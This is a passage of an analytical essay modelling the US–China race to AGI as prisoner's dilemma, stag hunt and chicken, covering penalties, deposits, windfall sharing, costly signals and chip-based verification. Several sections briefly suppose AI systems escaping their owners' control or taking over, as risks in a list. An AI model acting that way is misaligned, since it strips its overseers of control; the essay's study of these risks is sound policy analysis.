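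The punishment they examine is known as a grim trigger. Both countries hold back until one accelerates, and from then on both accelerate permanently. Holding back is worthwhile if

p/(1 − p) × (C − D) + c > (1 − p)g + p(F − D)

The left side is what a rival loses by cheating: the difference between cautious and accelerated returns in every interim round, plus the shared danger c. The right side is what it gains from racing alone for one round: a head start worth g if AGI arrives in that round, or the extra return F − D if it doesn't.

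The table uses C = 5, D = 3, F = 8 and c = 10. It compares the running example, where g is 20, with the version in which defeat is permanent and g is 40.

| p | Expected rounds until AGI | Loss from cheating | Gain from cheating if g = 20 | Gain from cheating if g = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 28 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 14.7 | 9.5 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 12.5 | 22.5 |

With g at 20, restraint holds at p = 0.9 and narrowly fails at p = 0.5. The break-even point is about 0.52, so the countries must expect slightly more than two rounds for restraint to hold, or three and a half with g at 40. Restraint in this example depends entirely on the threat. Abraham and colleagues also study countries that fix their choice at the start and ignore what the rival does later. With these numbers, neither of those countries would choose caution at any value of p.

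The threat is credible because a country that has been cheated has positive fear, meaning that it prefers racing to holding back once its rival races. It therefore loses nothing by carrying out the punishment. Abraham and colleagues state this assumption in a footnote, and it would fail in chicken.

The model holds p constant. In practice, p should fall as AGI gets closer, so two countries might hold back for years while p is 0.9, then find cheating profitable once it drops to 0.5. A government that foresees this expects less future cooperation, which gives it a reason to cheat earlier. The model also assumes that accelerating affects who gets AGI first but not when it arrives. If racing brings AGI sooner, cheating shortens the period in which the rival can retaliate.

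The condition also assumes that the rival notices cheating after one round. If the model is extended to allow later detection, with p = 0.9 and g still at 20, a player loses by cheating undetected for five rounds but gains by cheating undetected for six. If a round lasts a month, inspectors would have to detect cheating in less than half a year to deter it.

The left side of the condition is also smaller if racing is profitable in the interim. Abraham and colleagues need C to be greater than D, so that two cautious countries earn more in that period than two that race. Yet they cite an estimate that AI could be worth 17.1 to 25.6 trillion dollars a year worldwide, and faster development might bring some of that forward. If D were 6 instead of 3, a country that cheated at p = 0.9 would lose 1 and gain 3.8. A long future would then no longer protect restraint, because each further round would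 add to the returns from racing.

### Racing towards an expected loss

In the earlier example, Tan's "suicide region", where countries deploy although they expect to lose by it, ran from a prize of 20 to a prize of 120. With a prize of 60, a country that deploys first has an even chance of winning 60 and an even chance of losing 100. It also gives up 10 to deploy, so it expects to lose 30. A country that lets its rival go first gives up nothing and wins nothing, but it expects to lose 50, so each tries to deploy first. An article published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly argues that nobody would build an ordinary product with a 50 percent chance of exploding, but a state will take such a chance if it thinks the alternative is certain defeat and the loss of its sovereignty.

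The article concludes that trust can't stop the race, and Tan expects voluntary pause agreements to fail, but his figures support a more hopeful conclusion for part of the range. If each country gets 0 when neither ever deploys, then with the prize at 60, R is 0, T is −30 and S is −50. If both try to deploy and each has an even chance of being first, P is −40. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt. A country that was sure its rival would wait would also wait, because deploying first would give it −30 instead of 0.

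When the prize is above 120, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With a prize of 140, for example, the first to deploy expects to gain 10, so each side is tempted to deploy even if its rival would wait. On these figures, trust could work throughout the suicide region, but penalties become necessary above it. Tan expects the value of AGI to grow extremely fast, so a pause based on trust alone might hold for some years and then collapse as the prize grew.

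He also doubts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would slow a race that has already begun, because waiting protects neither side from disaster. The timing of the warning matters, because in RAND's one-shot model, where the race has not begun, an accident that raises c above g removes the temptation to race.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. One is a deposit, held in escrow or in a catastrophe bond, that a country or company pays in advance and forfeits if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. It forfeits the deposit even if no disaster follows, because after an existential disaster nobody would be left to collect. In theory, this solves the problem of timing, since the punisher already holds the money when the country or company makes its choice.

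To set the size of the deposit, Tan asks when deployment would be worthwhile for the two countries together. A disaster would cost them 200 in total, which raises the threshold in the example from 120 to 220. His "double liability rule" therefore sets the deposit at twice one country's loss, or 200. His formula charges the deposit only when the system proves unsafe, but in his text the owner forfeits it for any uncertified deployment. Under that stricter rule, a deposit of 100 would produce the same threshold.

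Tan accepts that no one could post a deposit equal to the cost of an existential disaster. He recommends the scheme mainly for smaller accidents and argues that even a partial deposit would raise the threshold for going first. Under his formula, a deposit of 40 in the example would raise it from 20 to 60. But he also concedes that a contender for total dominance might consider it worth losing the deposit.

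His other remedy is a "windfall clause", an agreement that the winner will hand over part of its gains. To delay deployment until the prize reached 220, the loser's share would have to be about 45 percent. In RAND's model, sharing a smaller portion has a similar effect. If the winner in the running example gave the loser 30, the first country to get AGI would have 90 and the other 50. The value of the head start would fall from 20 to 8, below the shared danger of 10, and the game would be a stag hunt without any penalty. But the winner has to keep this promise after becoming too strong for anyone to force it to. A sharing agreement would be more credible if the rival received its share during development, for instance through joint ownership.

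Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while both sides know that deployment is far away. But if the side that is behind learns its rival is about to finish, it might rush to deploy an unsafe system first, so he wants monitoring to be combined with a shared prize.

### A tax on deals between laboratories

Deposits need an authority that can collect them. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, tries to do without one. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm their activity does to others. Kapelko proposes a voluntary broker that pairs AI laboratories for cooperation, such as sharing computing power, data or design discoveries, and charges a fee on each deal to fund alignment research. As that research makes deployment safer, a smaller prize is enough to justify the risk, and the suicide region shrinks.

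The fee has to cover the harm from cooperation, which speeds up both laboratories and leaves less time for safety work. Kapelko sets it equal to the extra expected damage from each deal. Laboratories would pay if the broker cost them less than finding partners and negotiating terms on their own, and less than the deal was worth. Two laboratories that had already met might deal without the broker, so the broker would exclude any it caught from all later deals. Suppose a deal brings each laboratory 10 before a total fee of 4, which the two split. By avoiding the fee, a laboratory saves 2 once and risks losing 8 in every later round. With one deal per round, it will pay as long as it values the next round at more than a fifth of the present one. This grim trigger is more likely than RAND's to keep working as AGI approaches, because the gain from cheating is so small.

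The small gain also shows how little the mechanism requires of anyone. Only laboratories that cooperate pay the fee, so it does not reduce the temptation to race alone. The broker can reduce the harm from a race only by funding research that helps safety much more than capability. Kapelko proves that if too much of this research spills over into capability, no increase in the number of deals will let the fund win its race against the leading laboratory, and a rich broker funding the wrong projects would be worse than no broker.

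The proof that the suicide region closes in finite time also requires the loser to keep some share of the prize. With a deployment cost of 10 and a disaster cost of 100, the region closes only once deployment is 98.75 percent safe if the loser keeps a tenth of the prize, or 99.9 percent safe if it keeps a hundredth. In a contest for lock-in, where the loser keeps nothing, the region narrows as safety improves but never closes completely. Kapelko leaves open the problem that government projects could ignore the broker. He thinks this would do little harm in the American and Chinese cases, because export controls and investment restrictions already prevent their national programmes from cooperating.

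### Who could punish a great power?

Tan assumes a regulator that can take a deposit, but Kapelko points out that no global sovereign exists to do this. Aschenbrenner would give that role to an alliance of democracies, led by the United States, that gains a healthy lead and uses it to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". His precedent is nuclear non-proliferation, in which other countries received help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for not building weapons, and American military power backed the bargain.

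That bargain restrained countries that did not have the bomb, but nobody forced the United States or the Soviet Union to give up their weapons. It also needed the great powers to act together. The Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, argues that non-proliferation stalls without American, Russian and Chinese leadership, and that Russia and China now obstruct sanctions they once supported. Aschenbrenner's enforcer would start enforcing only after it had won the race, and nobody could then force it to show restraint. He writes of the "terrible temptation to use this power" and hopes that America's constitutional tradition will be enough to resist it. China would find the plan hard to distinguish from American lock-in, which gives it a reason to race.

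Economic sanctions are a weaker means of enforcement, but they are already in use. Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips, which are among the few things a racer needs from others before it has won. However, a penalty deters racing only if the racer can avoid it by holding back. Restrictions that stay in force whatever China does reduce its payoffs from restraint and racing equally, so China is just as tempted to race. They may slow China down, but to enforce restraint, Washington would have to loosen them when China held back and tighten them when it did not. Washington could do this by tying licences for chip sales to China's conduct in AI development.

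The governments concerned have not agreed to anything of the kind. After Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, the American account announced a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither comes with any means of enforcement or verification, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) in War on the Rocks. In November, Donald Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported, although Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, was calling for a ban.

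The United States and China would each struggle to find out whether their own firms were keeping an agreement, let alone prove it to each other. Lee and Hedlin (2026), in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, note that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of 15 million dollars a year, while its British counterpart has almost 90 million. China has wider legal powers over its companies, but it divides oversight among several ministries and agencies.

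The remaining enforcer is the rival itself. It needs no one's permission to abandon restraint, and in a prisoner's dilemma it will want to, so the grim trigger is the most believable punishment available to a great power. But using it restarts the race and exposes both sides to the danger they had agreed to avoid. It also works only between rivals who are close in the race. If one country is two years behind, its threat to speed up will not frighten the leader much, and it may prefer to threaten the leader's data centres.

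## The stag hunt and assurance

Penalties are necessary when a government would race even if it knew its rival was holding back. If neither government would, the game is a stag hunt, and each needs only good reason to believe the other will hold back. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race for superintelligence is a stag hunt, and they take most of their assumptions from people who want to race.

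### Why a decisive weapon might not be worth having

Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power without suffering retaliation. They also assume that governments understand this and respond rationally. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument. They add a third that they think the advocates share, that a state cares above all about its own survival, which scholars of international relations call defensive realism. On this view, the United States would race because it feared Chinese rule, not because it wanted to rule China.

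If the United States looked likely to succeed, China would expect to lose its nuclear deterrent and might attack American data centres and chip factories while it still could. It might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles to try to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman consider how the United States could avoid such an attack. China might not understand what superintelligence can do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its project, but China could notice the electricity use, the construction and the movements of researchers. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but only in a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. If China held back because it could steal the work as it progressed, the United States would gain no lead.

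The same assumptions make loss of control more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to overwhelm every other army could also overwhelm its owner's, though they don't estimate how likely a loss of control is. They also think the advantage would have to arrive suddenly, because other states would catch up or intervene if progress were gradual. But a sudden leap would leave the system's builders little time to work out how to control it, and competition would draw researchers away from that work.

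Even if a state kept control of its system, the few people in charge of the system would find it much easier to stage a coup, because they would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. They would have built it in secret and in haste, with no public say in its use. An American victory might therefore end the liberal democracy that Americans had raced to protect.

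This danger at home gives the weakest support for a stag hunt between states. It threatens a constitution more than a country's survival, so a state that cared only about survival might ignore it, and officials who expected to run the system might even welcome it. It also matters less to a one-party government, though a party leader could fear being replaced by whoever ran the project. War and loss of control threaten both sides more evenly. The threat of war also makes racing alone less tempting, because a rival that holds back can still attack.

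### From dangers to payoffs

For the rivalry to be a stag hunt, the dangers must push T below R while P stays above S. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a table in which mutual restraint gives each side 10 and mutual racing gives each side 1. When the row player holds back and the column player races, the table lists payoffs of 2 and 0, in that order. Readers usually take the first number as the row player's, which would give 2 to the side that held back and 0 to the side that raced. Restraint would then be better whatever the rival does, and the players would have no dilemma. But the text describes a game in which a player does better to race if its rival races. That requires giving the first number to the column player, so that T is 2 and S is 0. The order is probably a slip, and the argument doesn't depend on it.

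In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar table by starting from the prisoner's dilemma they attribute to advocates of racing and changing one payoff at a time.

| Stage of the argument | T | R | P | S | Temptation | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The advocates' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
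| Winning is worth less than they think | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation is worth more than they think | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

P falls because AI could cause a catastrophe in several independent ways. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, a run of social shocks that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Alignment research alone would deal only with takeover. If each of the five had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. Racing would also make safety research less useful. A test showing that a model is dangerous doesn't help a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop, and a developer that moves twice as fast has half as long to study each generation of systems.

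The temptation payoff, T, falls because the first country to build AGI may not dominate anyone. It might need a very large lead in capability, and rivals could steal its models, train their own on its outputs or sabotage its data centres. The reward for mutual cooperation, R, rises because agreements, perhaps backed by some deterrence, would reduce the remaining dangers.

Some of these changes look incomplete. A lone racer that neglects safety runs many of the same risks as two racers, so the first change should have lowered T as well as P. If winning brings less domination, losing should hurt less, so S should have risen when T fell. Both corrections would further weaken the case for racing. The rise in R is harder to accept, because it assumes that cooperation works. Without that rise, T and R are equal, and a government loses nothing by racing against a restrained rival. The stag hunt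 in the last row therefore depends partly on a successful agreement, and can't fully explain why the rivals would reach one. Lowering T to reflect the danger of racing alone would have been a better way to arrive at a stag hunt.

Katja Grace argues that racing may not be in even a selfish AI developer's interest. She compares developers to rival cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The cities' hurry doesn't show that any of them would gain by finishing first. One reply is that the comparison makes restraint look safer than it is, because soldiers from a neighbour's horse would attack other cities too. If a rival's AI escapes control, the country that held back also suffers, and if the AI obeys, the rival ends up in control.

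The reply is right about fear, and Grace may still be right about temptation. If both are right, the game is a stag hunt, because a city has good reason to leave its horse outside when its neighbours have done so, but gains little by waiting when a neighbour is already opening its gates.

### Rivals who see it differently

These arguments are about what a well-informed government should want, but an actual government might think the danger is small. The governments in Katzke and Futerman's argument know that superintelligence would be decisive, but they could still expect to control it, since experts disagree about how hard control would be. In the model from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, suppose disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good. A government that puts the winner's chance of losing control at 20 percent is not tempted to race against a restrained rival, but a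 government that puts it at 5 percent is. If these two governments face each other and know each other's views, both will race.

A government might also want supremacy for its own sake. Defensive realism assumes that governments don't, but advocates of racing make that assumption hard for a rival to accept. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". They think such plans would give China and Russia clear reason to worry. Amodei's purpose may be entirely defensive, but Beijing would have to trust him on that.

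Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a government whose rival will race anyway. Most of the danger would then exist whatever the government did, and racing could at least reduce its chance of defeat. They decline to say whether the government should race if it were certain of its rival's choice. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a government that races gives its rival a reason to race too and may create the contest it expected. This is a good answer if the rival acts from fear, but a rival tempted by victory would race in any case and would prefer that the other side hold back.

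### How sure a government has to be

Even if both sides have stag hunt preferences, neither can be certain of the other. Let q be the probability that the rival shows restraint. A government that holds back expects qR + (1 − q)S, and a government that races expects qT + (1 − q)P. Holding back is better if q(R − T) is greater than (1 − q)(P − S), which means that

q > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

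The right side is the belief threshold. Its numerator is fear, and its denominator is fear plus what a government would lose by racing against a rival that was holding back. When the threshold is high, a small doubt about the rival is enough to make racing the better choice.

In RAND's model, the threshold is g/c, the value of the head start divided by the shared danger. In the stag hunt version of the running example, g is 20 and c is 30, so each country holds back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same.

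The published arguments for a stag hunt imply very different thresholds.

| Source of the payoffs | R | T | P | S | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman, with the numbers reversed | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, last stage | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Running example, loser gets 20 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Running example, loser gets −20 | 50 | 48 | 20 | −8 | 0.93 |

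Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers matters, so 0.33 is not an estimate. This is a serious limitation, because the order is enough to identify a stag hunt but not to determine how much trust the game requires.

Katzke and Futerman expect states to hold back if they can trust one another "to even a limited extent", because the threshold falls as mutual restraint becomes better relative to mutual racing. The formula doesn't support this as a general rule, since the gap between R and P does not appear in it. If S in their table fell from 0 to −20 while R and P stayed the same, the threshold would rise from 0.11 to 0.72. Permanent defeat has this effect because it lowers S, the payoff to a country that holds back alone.

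One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples shows how demanding the threshold can be. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned only with its survival would build. If either disaster counts as −100 and anything else as 0, the expected payoff is −10 for building and −20 for waiting.

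They use the example to show that a state may rationally endanger humanity, and argue that both countries would still prefer that neither built. That is true here, since the United States gets 0 if neither builds (R) and −10 if it builds, whatever China does (T and P). But it gets −100 if only China builds (S), so it does better by holding back only if it is more than 90 percent confident that China will too. It is 80 percent confident, so it does better by building. If victory were worth even an eighth as much as disaster costs, the United States would want to build even when it was sure China wouldn't, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

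Lock-in raises the threshold in the same way in RAND's model. If the loser's payoff falls from 20 to −20, g rises from 20 to 28. With the danger still at 30, the game remains a stag hunt, but each country must be 93 percent sure that the other will cooperate. If the loser's payoff falls to −30, the threshold reaches 100 percent, and with any lower payoff the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

In the model of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, fear of losing doesn't make it more tempting to race against a rival who holds back, but it does raise how confident a side must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. With a 20 percent chance of losing control and a disaster nine times as bad as victory is good, that threshold is 44 percent if defeat is as bad as victory is good, and 62 percent if defeat is three times as bad.

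### When racing is the safer bet

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished the equilibrium that is best for everyone from the one that is safer when the other player's move is uncertain, which they called risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two players and two moves, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose move does better against a rival who is equally likely to make either move. Mutual restraint in a stag hunt is therefore risk-dominant if the belief threshold, the probability of the rival's restraint above which restraint is the better move, is below one half.

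In the running example, a country that thinks its rival equally likely to hold back or race expects 45 from restraint and 50 from racing. Racing is therefore risk-dominant, although mutual restraint would give each country 70 and mutual racing only 40. In RAND's model, restraint becomes the safer bet once the danger is more than twice the value of the head start. If the head start is worth 20 (g = 20) and the danger is between 20 and 40, the rivals are in a stag hunt where racing is the safer bet.

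Small disagreements about the danger can make this worse. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993) how players with slightly different private information can end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Suppose each country makes its own estimate of the danger, and the estimates usually differ a little. Neither country can rule out a danger below 20. A country whose estimate is below 20 will race whatever its rival does. A country whose estimate is 21 would hold back only if it were about 95 percent sure that its rival would too, but it thinks the rival's estimate could easily be below 20, so it races. A country at 22 can work this out, so it races as well. The same reasoning applies to every estimate below 40. At 40, a country that thinks its rival equally likely to have a higher or lower estimate is just confident enough to hold back. Two countries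 that both put the danger at 35 would therefore race, though each would prefer that neither did.

Giving both governments the same evidence in public may therefore be more effective than persuading each separately that AI is dangerous, because each would then know the other's estimate and know that the other knew its own. Abraham and colleagues similarly argue that the United States and China need ways to share information until they have common knowledge of the risks.

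### Pledges and costly signals

The easiest form of assurance to give is a promise. Katzke and Futerman suggest a conditional pledge, in which one side commits to restraint if the other does too. In a stag hunt, a sincere government has no reason to break such a pledge if it expects the other side to keep its own.

But a government that intends to race would also make the pledge. In the running example, a racer gets 60 if its rival holds back and 40 if its rival races, so it gains 20 whenever the rival believes a false promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise to cooperate in a stag hunt carries little information when the speaker wants the listener to cooperate in either case. Katzke and Futerman accept that a public statement is a weak commitment, and they doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. A pledge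 can still help two sincere rivals who are unsure only which equilibrium the other expects.

A signal is more convincing if a dishonest government would be unwilling to send it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), where states that want only security try to distinguish themselves from states that want to exploit others. The gesture must require enough sacrifice to deter a dishonest government, but not so much that a sincere one won't make it.

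RAND's payoffs show how narrow that range can be. Suppose that both countries will race unless one of them makes a convincing gesture, and that a head start is worth 20. A sincere government puts the danger at 30. If its gesture persuades the rival to join it in restraint, its payoff rises from 40 to 70, so it would give up as much as 30 to make the gesture. A deceiver puts the danger at 10 and would race as soon as the rival relaxed. Its payoff would rise from 60 to 80, so it would give up as much as 20. Only a sincere government would make a gesture that lowers its payoff by between 20 and 30. If permanent defeat reduces the loser's payoff to −20, the deceiver would give up as much as 28, and the range shrinks to between 28 and 30. Permanence therefore makes good faith harder to prove as well as more necessary.

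Kydd's main example of reassurance is the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted deep cuts in missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan and in 1988 announced that the Soviet armed forces would lose half a million troops. A leader planning to attack Western Europe would hardly have given up so much of the means to do it. The best gestures, like these, hurt a racer more than anyone else. In AI, a government might hand over part of its stock of advanced chips to a joint project, or stop its largest training runs before its rival has agreed to anything. Either would mainly hurt a government that meant to win. But either would also leave a sincere government further behind if its rival raced, whereas Gorbachev had a nuclear arsenal to protect him if his gestures failed.

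The two sides can limit that exposure by moving in small steps, each giving up a little and waiting for the other to match it. A smaller step doesn't lower the belief threshold, since it reduces the possible gains and losses in the same proportion, but it lets a government learn about its rival while risking only a loss it can recover from. A country that loses a month of progress because its rival cheated has learned how the rival behaves and can still resume development.

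### Telling protection from attack

Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states that want only safety often frighten one another, because steps that protect one state usually make others less safe, and the others respond in kind. How bad this gets depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can buy only defensive weapons, which protects it without alarming its neighbours and shows that it has no plans to attack. If they can't, and attackers also have the advantage, even peaceful states may have to arm as though they were planning a war.

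Superintelligence, as advocates of racing describe it, belongs in this last category. Whoever finishes first wins, and the system that would protect a country from its rival could also conquer the rival. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence projects would be distinguishable from most civilian AI. That matters for verification, but it wouldn't help a rival tell a defensive project from an aggressive one. An agreement that allowed only defensive projects would therefore offer little assurance, and rivals would do better to agree on whether anyone may build the system at all.

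Other purchases are easier to interpret. A country that hides its nuclear submarines better or protects its command systems becomes harder to disarm but no better able to disarm others. In RAND's model, such measures raise the loser's payoff. If they brought it from −20 back to 20, the belief threshold would fall from 93 to 67 percent without either government trusting the other more. Securing AI models against theft is more ambiguous because it prevents a rival from catching up and also hides the laboratory's work.

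### What verification has to achieve

Inspection can directly raise a government's confidence that its rival is holding back. Suppose a country thinks its rival is equally likely to be racing or holding back, and inspectors would catch a racer half the time. If they find nothing, the country should raise its estimate that the rival is holding back to two-thirds, which just reaches the threshold in the running example. To reach 93 percent from the same starting point, the inspectors would have to catch about 93 percent of racers. Katzke and Futerman are right that verification needn't be perfect, but lock-in leaves much less room for error.

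Inspectors do more good if they report early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose that, with probability d, a country learns of its rival's cheating at once and can join the race without losing ground. The cheater then faces an ordinary race instead of an unopposed one. Adding this to RAND's model reduces the threshold from g/c to (1 − d)g/c. A 50 percent chance of early warning cuts the 93 percent threshold to 47 percent. The same chance would turn the prisoner's dilemma that arises when the loser's payoff is −80 into a stag hunt with a threshold of two-thirds. For this to work, each country must keep its researchers and computers ready to resume, and its rival may mistake that readiness for preparation to race.

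Inspections open enough to prove compliance with an arms control agreement may also reveal secrets that help an enemy. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this conflict between transparency and security explains why arms control is rare. The conflict is worst for technologies that have similar military and civilian versions and that a country uses throughout its economy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control is unlikely to succeed for AI in general, but they are more hopeful about superintelligence because it needs enormous data centres and no economy depends on it yet. They add that states would accept some loss of secrecy to avoid such a dangerous race.

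Katzke and Futerman also think that satellites and other national intelligence would make a superintelligence project very hard to hide. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are less confident. Satellites can show a data centre and its power supply, but other countries have no reliable way to see what its computers are doing. A large centre could serve customers one day and train a dangerous model the next. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their case would weaken if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Harack and colleagues assume both from the start, so that their proposals don't depend on today's large, visible data centres.

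### How one country could check another's computers

Harack and colleagues focus their proposals on chips, which inspectors can count and control more easily than data or algorithms. In their main proposal, computers in the inspected country's data centre produce cryptographic commitments as they work. These are short codes that fix exactly what data, program and model the computers used without revealing any of it. The country later sends the actual material to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. Computers there confirm that the material matches the codes, run the other country's tests on it, and release only the results. This keeps the inspected country's model secret. It also keeps the tests secret, so nobody can design a model just to pass them.

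Harack and colleagues describe two sources for the codes. Some advanced chips already have "confidential computing" features, which protect data during processing and can prove what program ran. Alternatively, new devices in a data centre's network equipment could record the traffic between machines. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install these devices in as little as several months, whereas new features inside AI chips would take years to spread and would be hard for a foreign government to trust. But they also say the difficulty and cost of installing the network devices at scale are unknown. Either approach requires both countries to inspect the hardware and keep monitoring it. Spies and satellites would still have to look for undeclared data centres.

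Their assessment of what states could verify depends heavily on the agreement.

| Type of agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
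| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States could check a joint project sooner than any other form of restraint. Harack and colleagues compare it to the European Coal and Steel Community, through which former enemies managed industries that each might have used for war. Members can see what they have put in and what the project does with it, but not whether one of them is running a second project elsewhere. A rival who feared a secret race would therefore still want rules on computation in data centres.

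The most encouraging evidence concerns companies. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one of them without exposing the data. He thinks AI companies and their overseers could use this approach at scale now. Outside auditors can usually only question a model and read its replies, and this approach would let a developer give them much deeper access. But he considers existing confidential computing inadequate for state secrets, because it wasn't designed to resist the United States or China. The organisations in the demonstration also wanted it to succeed, which made it a much easier test than inspection between rivals.

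Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also concludes that several research problems need significant progress before states can confidently verify rules on large-scale AI. Harack and colleagues expect a few years of intense work to be enough for data centres, if governments decide to do it. Governments can start without a treaty, for example by keeping AI facilities away from secret military sites so that inspectors could visit later without learning much else. An agreement signed before better verification methods are ready would have to rely on satellites, spies and visiting inspectors. These can often establish that a data centre exists but can't reliably show what it is computing.

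## Chicken, commitment and brinkmanship

Inspections and costly gestures can reassure a government that would race only because it expects its rival to race. But some governments are playing chicken. They would give in to a racing rival rather than race too, because they think a contest ending in war or loss of control over AI would be even worse than the rival's permanent control.

### Subjection or catastrophe

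Arthur Compton, a physicist who led the Manhattan Project's plutonium research, preferred subjection to catastrophe. Some of his colleagues had worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him, reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of that catastrophe had been above about three in a million. If stopping had meant certain Nazi rule, that threshold would imply that he considered the end of mankind more than 300,000 times as bad as Nazi rule.

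In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan for the opposite view, "Better dead than Red". Katzke and Futerman take a position in between. They think a government that cares only about its survival would rate being at its enemy's mercy as no better or worse than perishing with everyone else.

To see which game follows from each view, let mutual restraint be worth 0, a safe victory 1, subjection −1 and catastrophe −D. Suppose a lone racer has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and if both race and avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win.

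| Risk of catastrophe if both race | D below 3 | D from 3 to 9 | D from 9 to 18 | D above 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Harmony | Harmony |
| 15 percent | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |

The game is chicken only if catastrophe is clearly worse than subjection and a second racer adds more danger than the first. But if catastrophe is too much worse, the game becomes harmony, in which each side does best to hold back whatever the other does. Someone who applied Compton's threshold literally would be in harmony in both rows, because a 10 percent risk would stop him from racing even against a rival that held back.

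Someone who thinks subjection is at least as bad as catastrophe can't be playing chicken at all. Let W be the value of victory and s the cost of subjection, and let p1 and p2 be the chances of catastrophe with one racer and with two. Fear is then

(1 − p2)(W + s)/2 + (p2 − p1)(s − D)

The first term is the benefit of contesting the result, because a racer that avoids catastrophe has an even chance of victory instead of certain defeat. The second term is the effect of the extra danger, which counts against racing only if D is greater than s. If D is no greater than s, fear is positive. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if the government values victory enough to accept the risk of racing alone, and a stag hunt if it doesn't.

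Permanence raises s, so here too it can turn chicken into a prisoner's dilemma, even for a government that thinks catastrophe is worse than subjection. If D is 5 and a race between two rivals carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe, the game changes once subjection is more than twice as bad as victory is good.

Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook argued about the same ranking in 1958. Russell said he would accept communist domination if the only alternative was nuclear war, partly because he expected such a tyranny to soften with time. Hook thought free countries had to be willing to risk the war. If the tyranny could last forever, Russell would lose that part of his argument, but not the part about the deaths a nuclear war would cause. In the 1940s, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Russell himself had wanted Washington to threaten Moscow with war. By 1958,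 the main change was in the likely result of such a war.

### Which side gives way

In the chicken version of the running example, T is 80, R is 70, S is 40 and P is 25. Both equilibria in which one side races and the other yields are stable, but the players cannot tell from the payoffs which of them should yield.

In a third equilibrium, each side is unsure what the other will do. If the rival races with probability y, restraint has an average payoff of 70 − 30y and racing has one of 80 − 55y. These are equal when y is 0.4, so if each side races 40 percent of the time, neither can gain by changing its odds. Both then race 16 percent of the time, only one races 48 percent of the time, and neither races 36 percent of the time. Each side's average payoff is 58, compared with 70 under mutual restraint and 60 if they tossed a coin to decide who yields.

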